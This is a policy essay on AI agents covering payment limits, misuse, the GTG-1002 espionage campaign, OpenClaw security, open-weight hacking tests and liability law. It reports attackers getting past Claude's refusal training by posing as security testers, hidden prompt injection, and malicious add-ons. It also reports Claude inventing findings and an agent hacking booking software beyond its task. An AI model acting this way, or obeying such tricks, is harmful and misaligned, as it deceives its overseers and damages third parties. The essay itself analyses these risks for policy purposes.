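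A legislature could cap a customer's loss at $50 when an agent exceeds a recorded limit and make the agent's company pay the rest. If the bank had to pay instead, it would have even more reason to block agents. But the agent's company may be a start-up that cannot pay, so the bank could refund the customer first and then recover the money from the company. A mandate recording the limit would prevent most false claims by customers who regret an expensive holiday and say they had set a limit of $200.

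Refunds from the seller are simpler when the seller can resell what it sold. A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines to let passengers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, or to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment, for bookings made at least a week before departure. If the airline offers cancellation, a customer who notices that evening that her agent bought a $900 ticket when a cheaper flight was available can get all her money back without proving whose fault it was. A longer period would catch more mistakes, but airlines would bear the cost of seats left empty by errors they did not cause. A refund right doesn't help a customer who paid a fake airline or who never learns about the cheaper flight.

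The banks have relied mostly on warnings, though they have also tried to block agents. Citi updated its online user agreement to caution customers against outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). But CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that customers have been giving agents their usernames and passwords in breach of their banks' terms. They may not have read the terms, or may have decided that the convenience was worth the risk.

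Customers can do little to prevent losses even if they read every warning. They cannot see instructions hidden in a web page or commissions hidden in a prompt, and an agent can finish a purchase before they look at their phones. JPMorgan tells customers to monitor the agent but does not promise to screen its transactions for "predictability, practicality or appropriateness". The bank is better placed to do some of this monitoring, because it already reviews transfers for fraud and can compare a payment with millions of others. If a warning makes customers bear the whole loss, the bank has less reason to improve those checks.

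Limits built into a service work even when the customer is not paying attention. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. The assistants can prepare trades for the customer to approve, but they cannot make payments or withdraw money. A deceived assistant therefore cannot send a customer's savings to a thief, though the customer might still approve a bad trade.

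## Users who misuse agents or run their own

Scalable Capital can limit what an AI assistant does with a customer's savings because the assistant has to go through the bank's platform. People who want to misuse an agent look for ways around such limits, and their chances of success depend on where the agent and its model run. The developer can notice the misuse and close the account if every request goes to its servers, but it never sees the requests if the user runs both the agent and the model on a private computer.

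Curl and Rozenshtein would hold users responsible for deliberate misuse, as criminal law does. But the threat of prosecution does little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Governments therefore have reason to ask how developers, software authors and hosting companies could make misuse harder, even though the user is to blame.

### The Claude Code campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that spies were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated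 that the agent did 80 to 90% of the practical work. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as which data to steal and when to start exploiting the weaknesses the agent had found.

Anthropic could reconstruct much of this because the requests had passed through its servers. It saw thousands of requests, at times several a second, far faster than a person could type. It also saw that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. But Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. It found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams, and Anthropic's records would not show what those teams did without Claude.

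Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the software that flags suspicious requests and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Anthropic missed the start of the campaign. The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, which was enough to get around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. Only their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic's report gives no start date, so outsiders cannot judge how long detection took. Like the safety systems that blocked Hugging Face's investigators, Claude could not distinguish attackers from defenders by their requests alone.

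### Checks on users and their cost to privacy

A developer could check customers' identities before giving them a powerful agent, for example by asking for a passport or proof of employment. GTG-1002 would then have needed documents to support its story. But a state can forge documents or set up a real company, and criminals can buy access from someone who has already passed the check. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blames a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks partly on "illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

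Identity checks would take away honest users' anonymity. Someone who asks an assistant about an illness or an abusive employer may not want their name linked to the question, and a large collection of passports attracts thieves. Checking only the customers who want risky functions would reduce these problems.

Developers can also monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. Each request in an attack may look harmless, so the monitoring has to cover an account's activity over days or weeks, and the developer has to keep and analyse more of every customer's work. False alarms make this more intrusive. If a developer had 10 million accounts, 100 of them belonging to attackers, and its software flagged 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. Staff might read the private conversations or source code of about 110 innocent people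 for every attacker they found. Meta's planned encrypted version of Muse would prevent such reading, but it would also protect attackers.

Under tiered access, everyone can use the ordinary agent, but only people the developer has vetted can use its riskier abilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme works this way. Most customers can stay anonymous, but defenders have to tell the developer who they are and what they protect. A researcher without an employer might fail the vetting. Tiered access also stops working if people can defeat the safeguards on the ordinary agent. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated technique that could do this even to the best-defended systems.

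Finally, developers can share what they learn about attackers, since a group that loses its Claude accounts can try another company's model. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, now includes the 2025 campaign. Anthropic has continued to publish reports on attackers, and the threat library Malpedia lists 37 group labels under its September 2026 report.

A public report can describe a group without identifying any individual customer. Companies could block attackers faster by privately exchanging account names, payment details and internet addresses. But a person wrongly suspected by one company might then lose access to several services at once without knowing why. A law that encouraged such exchanges could require companies to notify the people affected and hear their appeals, while letting companies delay notice that would harm an investigation. California's SB 53 does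 not specifically require any of these measures.

### Who is responsible for OpenClaw

These measures depend on a company that controls access. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent, and no company controls access to the agent itself. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025, and by April 2026 the project claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or a rented server. Users send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can clear their inboxes, reserve tables and check them in for flights.

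Several groups share the agent builder's work. The project's maintainers write the software that gives a model its tools. Other people write add-ons, called skills, and publish them on the ClawHub marketplace. The user chooses the skills, the accounts the agent can reach, and the model, which may be a commercial one such as Claude or one the user has downloaded. The user is therefore the deployer, the end user and partly the builder.

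The *Security trust model* in OpenClaw's documentation assigns most of the responsibility to the person who runs the agent. By default, the agent can run commands on the user's computer without asking. The maintainers call this intentional and do not consider it a vulnerability by itself. Anyone who can send the agent a message can use its powers, so the user has to decide who may contact it and what it may access. The maintainers also advise users to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage in advance. They do not treat it as a flaw to fix if hidden text tricks the model without bypassing any of the software's controls.

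This arrangement suits an expert who runs the agent on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it. It is harder on someone who installs OpenClaw to tidy an inbox and doesn't know what the default settings allow. The maintainers could make the agent ask before running commands, and experts could turn this off. That change would take much less effort than having millions of users study the settings, although some users would approve every request without reading it.

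A government could require safe default settings, as Britain has done since 2024 by banning easily guessed default passwords on smart devices. Enforcement would be difficult, because anyone can publish a copy of open-source software with the old settings restored. Maintainers may also have little money for improvements. OpenClaw's maintainers described the project in its security policy as "a labor of love" with no budget to reward people who report flaws.

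### Security failures

Some of the early failures involved no attacker. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) cites a user who said OpenClaw sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. Khaleej Times reported that agents had taken other harmful actions, such as deleting an email inbox and sharing personal information.

Security researchers also found 341 malicious add-ons, called skills, on ClawHub, some of which posed as legitimate tools and stole login details, according to the security company ON2IT (2026). OpenClaw can find and activate skills by itself, so a user might not have chosen the harmful one. Criminals published fake OpenClaw installers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users*.

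An agent can also reveal more about its user than the user realises. AISI ran OpenClaw in an isolated environment and took steps to hide information from it. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

People who write malicious skills are the most to blame for the harm, but ClawHub can prevent more of it than most users can. ClawHub scans skills, hides suspicious ones and can ban their publishers. Removing a skill protects everyone who would otherwise have installed it from ClawHub. But a banned publisher can open a new account or distribute the skill through another website.

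### How governments responded

In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority called the AI agent OpenClaw a "Trojan horse" and told people and companies not to use such agents on sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). Soon afterwards the head of Britain's data protection authority called agentic AI a future concern, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*. By October the British authority was questioning developers about agents that had gone beyond their tests.

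China went further in March, when government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices restricting the use of OpenClaw, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Some notices banned it from office computers and from personal phones on the company's network, while others required approval before use. Employees who had already installed it had to tell their superiors. One source said the ban also covered the families of military personnel.

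China's national cybersecurity response centre advised state bodies and banks not to install OpenClaw on work devices, according to Heise's *AI bot hype in China*. The Chinese industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank warned the financial sector about AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

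Yet cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering start-ups millions of yuan to build products on OpenClaw, and Tencent and Alibaba released their own versions. These policies can be reconciled because a government that bans an agent from its own offices is acting as a deployer, which can weigh the risk to its own data and enforce the ban through its managers. The bans did not stop private companies or most people at home from using the agent.

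ThaiCERT, Thailand's cybersecurity response team, passed on advice that users should run OpenClaw in isolation, install add-ons only from trusted sources, and turn off automatic add-on updates so that attackers cannot use them to spread harmful code. But users would then have to install security fixes themselves.

The EU AI Act does little to regulate private users of OpenClaw. It does not count someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, and it exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. An employer that used OpenClaw to rank job applicants would still have duties once the Act's high-risk rules take effect.

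### When the model is also open-weight

A user who runs OpenClaw on Claude still depends on Anthropic for the model. Anthropic cannot change OpenClaw's settings, but it can monitor the requests to Claude and close the user's account. If the user downloads an open-weight model instead, the model's developer cannot monitor requests or cut off access.

| Intervention | OpenClaw with a commercial model | OpenClaw with a downloaded model |
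|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | The model developer can use them | No account to check or close |
| Monitoring of requests | The model developer can do it | The developer sees nothing |
| Refusals built into the model | They work unless the user finds a way around them | The user can remove them with further training |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Affects every user | Existing copies keep working |
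| Screening add-ons | ClawHub can do it | ClawHub can do it |
| Blocking the agent on websites and in payment systems | Possible if they recognise it | Possible if they recognise it |
| Action by a cloud host | Possible if the user rents a server | Possible if the user rents a server |
| Prosecution | Possible if the police can find the user | Possible, but with fewer records |

Cloud hosts matter more when users run a downloaded model. The most capable open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so many users rent powerful machines. A host knows who pays and can cut off a customer after a complaint, although it normally doesn't monitor what the customer's software does. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A state or a well-funded gang could avoid such a rule by buying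 its own machines.

Criminal law applies whatever kind of model a person uses. Someone who tells an agent to break into a company plainly intends the break-in, so the doubt about intent in the Hugging Face case does not arise. Finding that person is harder. Anthropic's records helped show what GTG-1002 had done, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model can delete the log.

Attackers already use such models. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in September 2026 defenders had seen no rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws. By 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software, which people combine with "cheap, capable open models" or with models they access through illegal resellers. The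 FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these programs, Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

The NCSC also found that the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections, and that ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks create conspicuous network activity, so a company that monitors its network can usually detect them. So for now, potential victims can do much to protect themselves, whichever model the attacker uses.

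### What an agent can do without safeguards

Tests published on 1 December 2026 suggest that the familiar weaknesses may not remain the main problem for long. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate way in for the model to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI asked three OpenAI models to break in without human help.

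| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, failed every time. The newer models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations. At the median cost of $168, attacks on 30 of these simulated networks would cost roughly $5,000 in model use.

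Real attacks would be harder in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

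Testing an open-weight model without safeguards is more realistic, because users can remove them. AISI found in July 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, at hacking between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large gains that closed models made from April 2026. A later assessment found that the open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models.

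### The dispute over restricting open-weight models

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models rather than restricting them immediately. The arguments for and against restrictions have changed less since then than the models have, but the hacking results of 2026 make the agency's position harder to defend for the most capable models.

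The argument for restricting releases is that nobody can undo them. OpenAI could stop using its prototype after the Hugging Face incident, but if it had published the model's parameters, it could not have stopped other people from using their copies. A ban on releasing models above a certain level of hacking ability would also give defenders more time. While only closed models have an ability, defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else gets it without comparable safeguards, as The Decoder points out.

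Opponents of restricting open-weight models can point to Hugging Face's investigation, which relied on one such model, GLM-5.2. A hospital or law firm can also download a model and use an agent without sending its records to another company. If only closed models were legal, a few developers would decide who may use the most capable systems and on what terms.

A national ban would also have limited reach. Chinese companies developed GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, and people in other countries can download them. An American law against releasing similar models would bind American developers, but attackers could still use the Chinese models. Keeping new models away from attackers would require China to adopt a similar rule, and the models already released would remain available even then.

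Developers could instead remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data. AISI found that this worked for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training could restore some of the removed knowledge. This would be harder for hacking, because finding and fixing a flaw in a program requires much of the knowledge needed to exploit it.

The case for restricting an open-weight model depends on how much it would add to what attackers can already do. The NCSC's evidence gives little support for banning current open-weight models, since the attacks it has seen rely on old weaknesses that organisations can fix. The case would be stronger for a model that could break into a network like Zero Energy for $168, because good basic security would no longer be enough. A government could require developers to test for that ability before publishing a model's parameters, and to give defenders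 access to any model that has it several months before release. The delay would help only if organisations used it to improve their security.

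## Liability after harm in US bills and EU law

Criminal law can punish someone who orders an agent to break into a company, but an agent can also do damage that nobody ordered. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), someone in Australia told an agent to find them a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away another customer's place. An agent that hacked a hospital's computers could do far more harm.

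Liability applies after harm occurs, but the prospect of having to pay can change what a company does before release. Suppose a developer expects its agents to cause 40 break-ins a year, each costing the victim $250,000, and better monitoring would prevent 30 of them for $3 million a year. The monitoring would save the developer $7.5 million a year in compensation if it were liable, but nothing if the victims bore their own losses. Making deployers liable can also affect their suppliers, because a business that may have to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to ask the builder for test results, logs and a promise of reimbursement.

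This incentive weakens if victims rarely win. If they could identify the agent and prove their case only one time in five, the developer would expect monitoring to save $1.5 million, which is less than it costs. The incentive therefore depends heavily on what a victim has to prove. Negligence law requires the victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the company pay even if it was careful.

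### Hacking without a hacker

If an employee broke into a supplier's computers to finish a task, prosecutors could charge the employee, and the supplier could sue. If an AI agent did the same, both the prosecution and the lawsuit might fail. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, but as in the Hugging Face case, the company may not have had that intent, and the law may not recognize it in an agent. Victims can sue under the Act, as Amazon did, but only over conduct that violates it, so a lack of intent can defeat their claims too.

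Employers usually have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and some scholars would extend this rule to AI agents. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort. An agent with no legal duties cannot commit a tort. If the law gave agents duties, a court could find that an agent had breached one and make the company behind it pay.

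Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an agent may do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In some cases, though, a victim who cannot prove intent can still sue for negligence, for example if the developer ignored signs that its agents were attacking other computers.

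The gap in liability is widest when an agent fails in a new way despite ordinary precautions. Under current law, developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. Few precautions for agents are well established yet. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. But he expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

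Victims may not need to explain how a model works to prove negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares an agent to a driverless car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from the event without examining the car's software. The comparison fits an agent that deletes a stranger's database, but it is weaker for one that chooses poorly among several reasonable options, because the court has no obvious rule for deciding what the agent should have done.

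### The administration's case for existing law

The Trump administration wants to use liability in place of much safety regulation. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that nothing would ensure safety better than making creators "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

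An advantage of existing law is that victims can use it now. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that judge-made law is flexible enough to handle new situations. He also named state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices as grounds for holding AI companies to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

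But existing law mostly makes creators liable only when they build something carelessly. Taken literally, Bessent's sentence would make them liable for whatever they build. That is strict liability, and it would probably require new legislation, which the administration wants to avoid. Ohm praised existing law but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, the written version of Ohm's proposal was narrower, covering serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents. It would apply to deployers as well as developers.

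Courts have also set few precedents on how careful companies must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to any harm, and whether users share the responsibility. Courts may settle these questions after years of lawsuits, but the agents will have changed by then.

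On 29 September AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety values, which Trump called "morally binding". A moral commitment gives a victim no right to compensation. A victim could still cite it in court as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable, and the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

### Four changes to who pays

California and the EU have changed their liability rules, and members of Congress have proposed two further changes. The table compares the four measures.

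| Measure | Who pays | Fault required | Damage covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Whoever is liable under other state law | Unchanged, often negligence | Unchanged | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Separate tests for each | Damage or loss from hacking | Proposed |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | None | Harm caused by agents, including to third parties | Draft |
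| EU product liability directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | None, but the product must be defective | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |

AB 316 is the narrowest of these measures. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and it bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In California, Air Canada could not have used that defence for its chatbot. But the statute creates no new duty, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. Courts will therefore have to distinguish the barred argument that an agent acted autonomously from the permitted argument that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

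The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the federal hacking law so that prosecutors and victims no longer need to find a human who intended the break-in. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's two tests. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. An operator, the business or person running the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Roll Call describes the operator's test more broadly as reckless deployment, which could cover a business that recklessly ignored a risk without knowing that the harm would happen.

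Both tests would carry criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. "Should have known" is an unusually low standard for a serious crime. Large developers measure their models' hacking ability before release, so they would rarely dispute what they should have known. They would dispute whether their safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. Hawley announced the plan on 29 September. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse still described it as planned on 2 October.

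Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft CLAIM Act on 7 October. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for the harm their agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties have no contract with the developer and have never used its product, so they could not have negotiated over the risk or chosen a safer agent.

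The EU directive replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if it refuses, or if the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult. These powers would help someone injured by an agent whose logs only the manufacturer can read.

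The AI LEAD Act, another federal bill, is probably the American proposal closest to the directive. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would let people sue AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and would let courts infer in some cases that a design defect caused the harm.

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for property or data used exclusively for work. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so an agent released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially. The directive does not cover a prototype that a developer never releases, like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

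### The AI Liability Directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that the product liability directive leaves out. It would have kept the requirement of fault in national law but made fault and causation easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output.

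Such rules would have helped the applicant whose CV a hiring agent marked down, because her loss is neither an injury nor property damage. They would also have helped companies, which cannot claim under the product liability directive. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

The incidents of 2026 have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, said that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, worry that gaps in the law leave the public and European businesses without full protection when an AI company's experiment causes harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient to address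 the risks from autonomous agents. Fines under the Act go to the authorities, however, so a company whose servers were damaged would still have to pay for repairs.

### One agent and a haulage firm

Suppose a food distributor tells its agent to book a Friday delivery with a haulier. Friday is full, so the agent uses a flaw in the haulier's website to get into the database and move another customer's booking, which corrupts the schedule. The haulier spends $60,000 on repairs and loses $340,000 in business. One company trained the model and built the agent, which the distributor only rents.

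In California, the haulier could sue both companies for negligence. Because of AB 316, neither could argue in its defence that the agent had acted autonomously. The distributor would probably win anyway if it had used the agent normally and had no warning. The developer would lose if it had omitted a standard precaution, such as monitoring for attacks on other companies' systems. Courts often reject negligence claims for lost income when there was no injury or property damage, so the haulier might also have to persuade the court that corrupted records count as damaged property.

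The AI Agent Accountability Act would avoid much of that last problem. The hacking law already defines loss to include the cost of restoring data and revenue lost when a service is interrupted, which covers most of the $400,000. The developer would pay if it knew the agent could hack and had not taken reasonable measures to prevent hacking. The distributor would not pay, since it asked for an ordinary delivery, but it might have to if the agent had broken into another haulier's website the week before and the distributor had left the agent running.

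If the final text of the CLAIM Act counts corrupted data and lost business as harm, the developer would have to pay even if its safeguards were excellent. The haulier would have to prove only that the agent caused the damage.

The haulier could not claim under the EU directive because it is a company. If the agent had also deleted family photographs from a driver's own phone, the driver could claim the restoration costs from the developer. In most EU countries, the haulier would have to prove fault under national law, without the help the withdrawn directive would have provided.

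| Rule | If the developer took reasonable care | If it omitted a standard precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law with AB 316 | The haulier bears the loss | The developer pays, if the damage is of the right kind |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The haulier bears the loss | The developer pays |
| CLAIM Act | The developer pays | The developer pays |
| EU product liability directive | The haulier bears the loss | The haulier bears the loss, unless national law helps |

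Of the four, only the CLAIM Act changes the result for a careful developer and so closes the gap that Weil describes. Its weakness is that the distributor, which could have prevented the damage by letting the agent use only the haulier's official booking system, has less reason to do so if someone else always pays. The law could keep that incentive by letting the developer recover part of the money from a careless deployer. The haulier would still receive full compensation without having to work out which company was more to blame.

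### The argument for strict liability

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes the case for holding developers strictly liable. A developer earns the profits from an advanced AI system but does not bear all the risk it creates for others. Economists call costs imposed on others negative externalities, and the usual remedy is to make whoever causes them pay.

Weil prefers strict liability to negligence partly because it gives developers more reason to do safety research. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Under negligence law, a developer that has adopted every established precaution gains little by inventing a better one. Under strict liability, it still has to pay for the remaining accidents, so it gains from preventing them. Strict liability is also simpler for courts, which do not have to decide what reasonable care requires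 in a technical field.

A catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay, so the threat of ordinary damages would not fully deter companies from risking one. Weil would therefore make companies pay punitive damages for near misses, small accidents that could easily have been much worse. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial recruits 100 people by deception and coercion. The drug causes each of them $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

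Courts would resist such an award. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Weil's award would be 200 times the compensation. The 0.2% figure is also hard to justify, and a jury that chose 0.02% instead would cut the award to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate these risks, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict a rule should be. A jury would at least know how one system had failed.

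Critics also fear that strict liability could hinder useful products. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whom Weil was answering, share this fear and see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Suppose an agent is worth $100 million a year to the public, earns its developer $20 million of that and causes $30 million of damage to strangers. Society gains $70 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose $10 million and might withdraw the agent. Weil would rather have the government subsidise products with wide benefits than let their makers leave strangers with the damage. A subsidy would work in this example, but officials would have to identify which products deserved one.

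### What insurers can and cannot do

Some developers would be unable to pay for even a moderate accident, and others may underestimate their risks. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could not deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money. Weil acknowledges that this partly regulates developers in advance. The requirement would start too late for a case like Hugging Face's, unless the law required cover for internal tests as well as deployment.

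Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity policy scholar, are more sceptical of liability and insurance. They point to cybersecurity, where many people expected insurers to make companies safer. Insurers struggled to learn which precautions worked, partly because attacks changed quickly and companies revealed little about them. An insurer of AI agents has only a few serious incidents to learn from, whereas car insurers can study millions of similar crashes. Douglas similarly argues in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that it is hard to judge what was foreseeable and what caused the harm when models fail in unpredictable ways.

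Liability can also make companies more secretive. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that after data breaches, lawyers often discouraged investigators from putting their findings in writing because victims might use a report in court. A developer facing strict liability would have less need to hide evidence of carelessness, since the case would no longer depend on it. But it would still want to hide evidence that its agent was involved and, under Weil's plan, how close the accident came to a catastrophe. Laws that require companies to report incidents and preserve agents' logs would limit this secrecy, provided that the penalty for hiding an incident exceeded the likely damages.

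The cybersecurity record weakens the case for relying on insurers to set safety standards more than it weakens the case for making developers pay. A compulsory policy ensures that there is money to compensate the haulier even if the insurer knows nothing about AI safety.

### Small and open-source developers

Strict liability could leave the market to the largest companies. A $400,000 judgment would have little effect on a company the size of OpenAI, but it could bankrupt a five-person start-up. Large developers can also cover their own losses, while a small one has to buy a policy from an insurer that may know little about its product. Strict liability might also do little to deter a start-up that has almost no assets to lose.

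Exempting small developers would solve the first problem, but their victims would bear the losses. Weil's insurance rule depends on what a model can do rather than on the company's size, so a start-up whose agent only sorts invoices would need little cover, while an equally small one whose agent could break into a haulier's database would need more. Even Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay sceptical of broad AI liability, questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks as users.

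Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because their developers cannot monitor or correct downloaded copies. If the distributor's agent runs on such a copy, the model's developer may be on another continent and may have earned nothing from the distributor. Making that developer strictly liable for every use could end free releases. Supporters of strict liability can reply that a developer chooses to give up control when it publishes the model, and can test it for dangerous abilities first.

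The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product and sells it, the company is liable for the product's defects. The volunteers who maintain OpenClaw would probably be exempt, while a company that sold a version of it would not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services.

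Weil thinks that a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified copy of its open model to build a biological weapon. But if an open model helped rival laboratories catch up, and a competitor then rushed out an unsafe system, the harm would be too indirect for a victim to realistically sue the company that published the model. Weil concludes that open models may need some direct regulation as well as liability.

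## Early and late intervention compared

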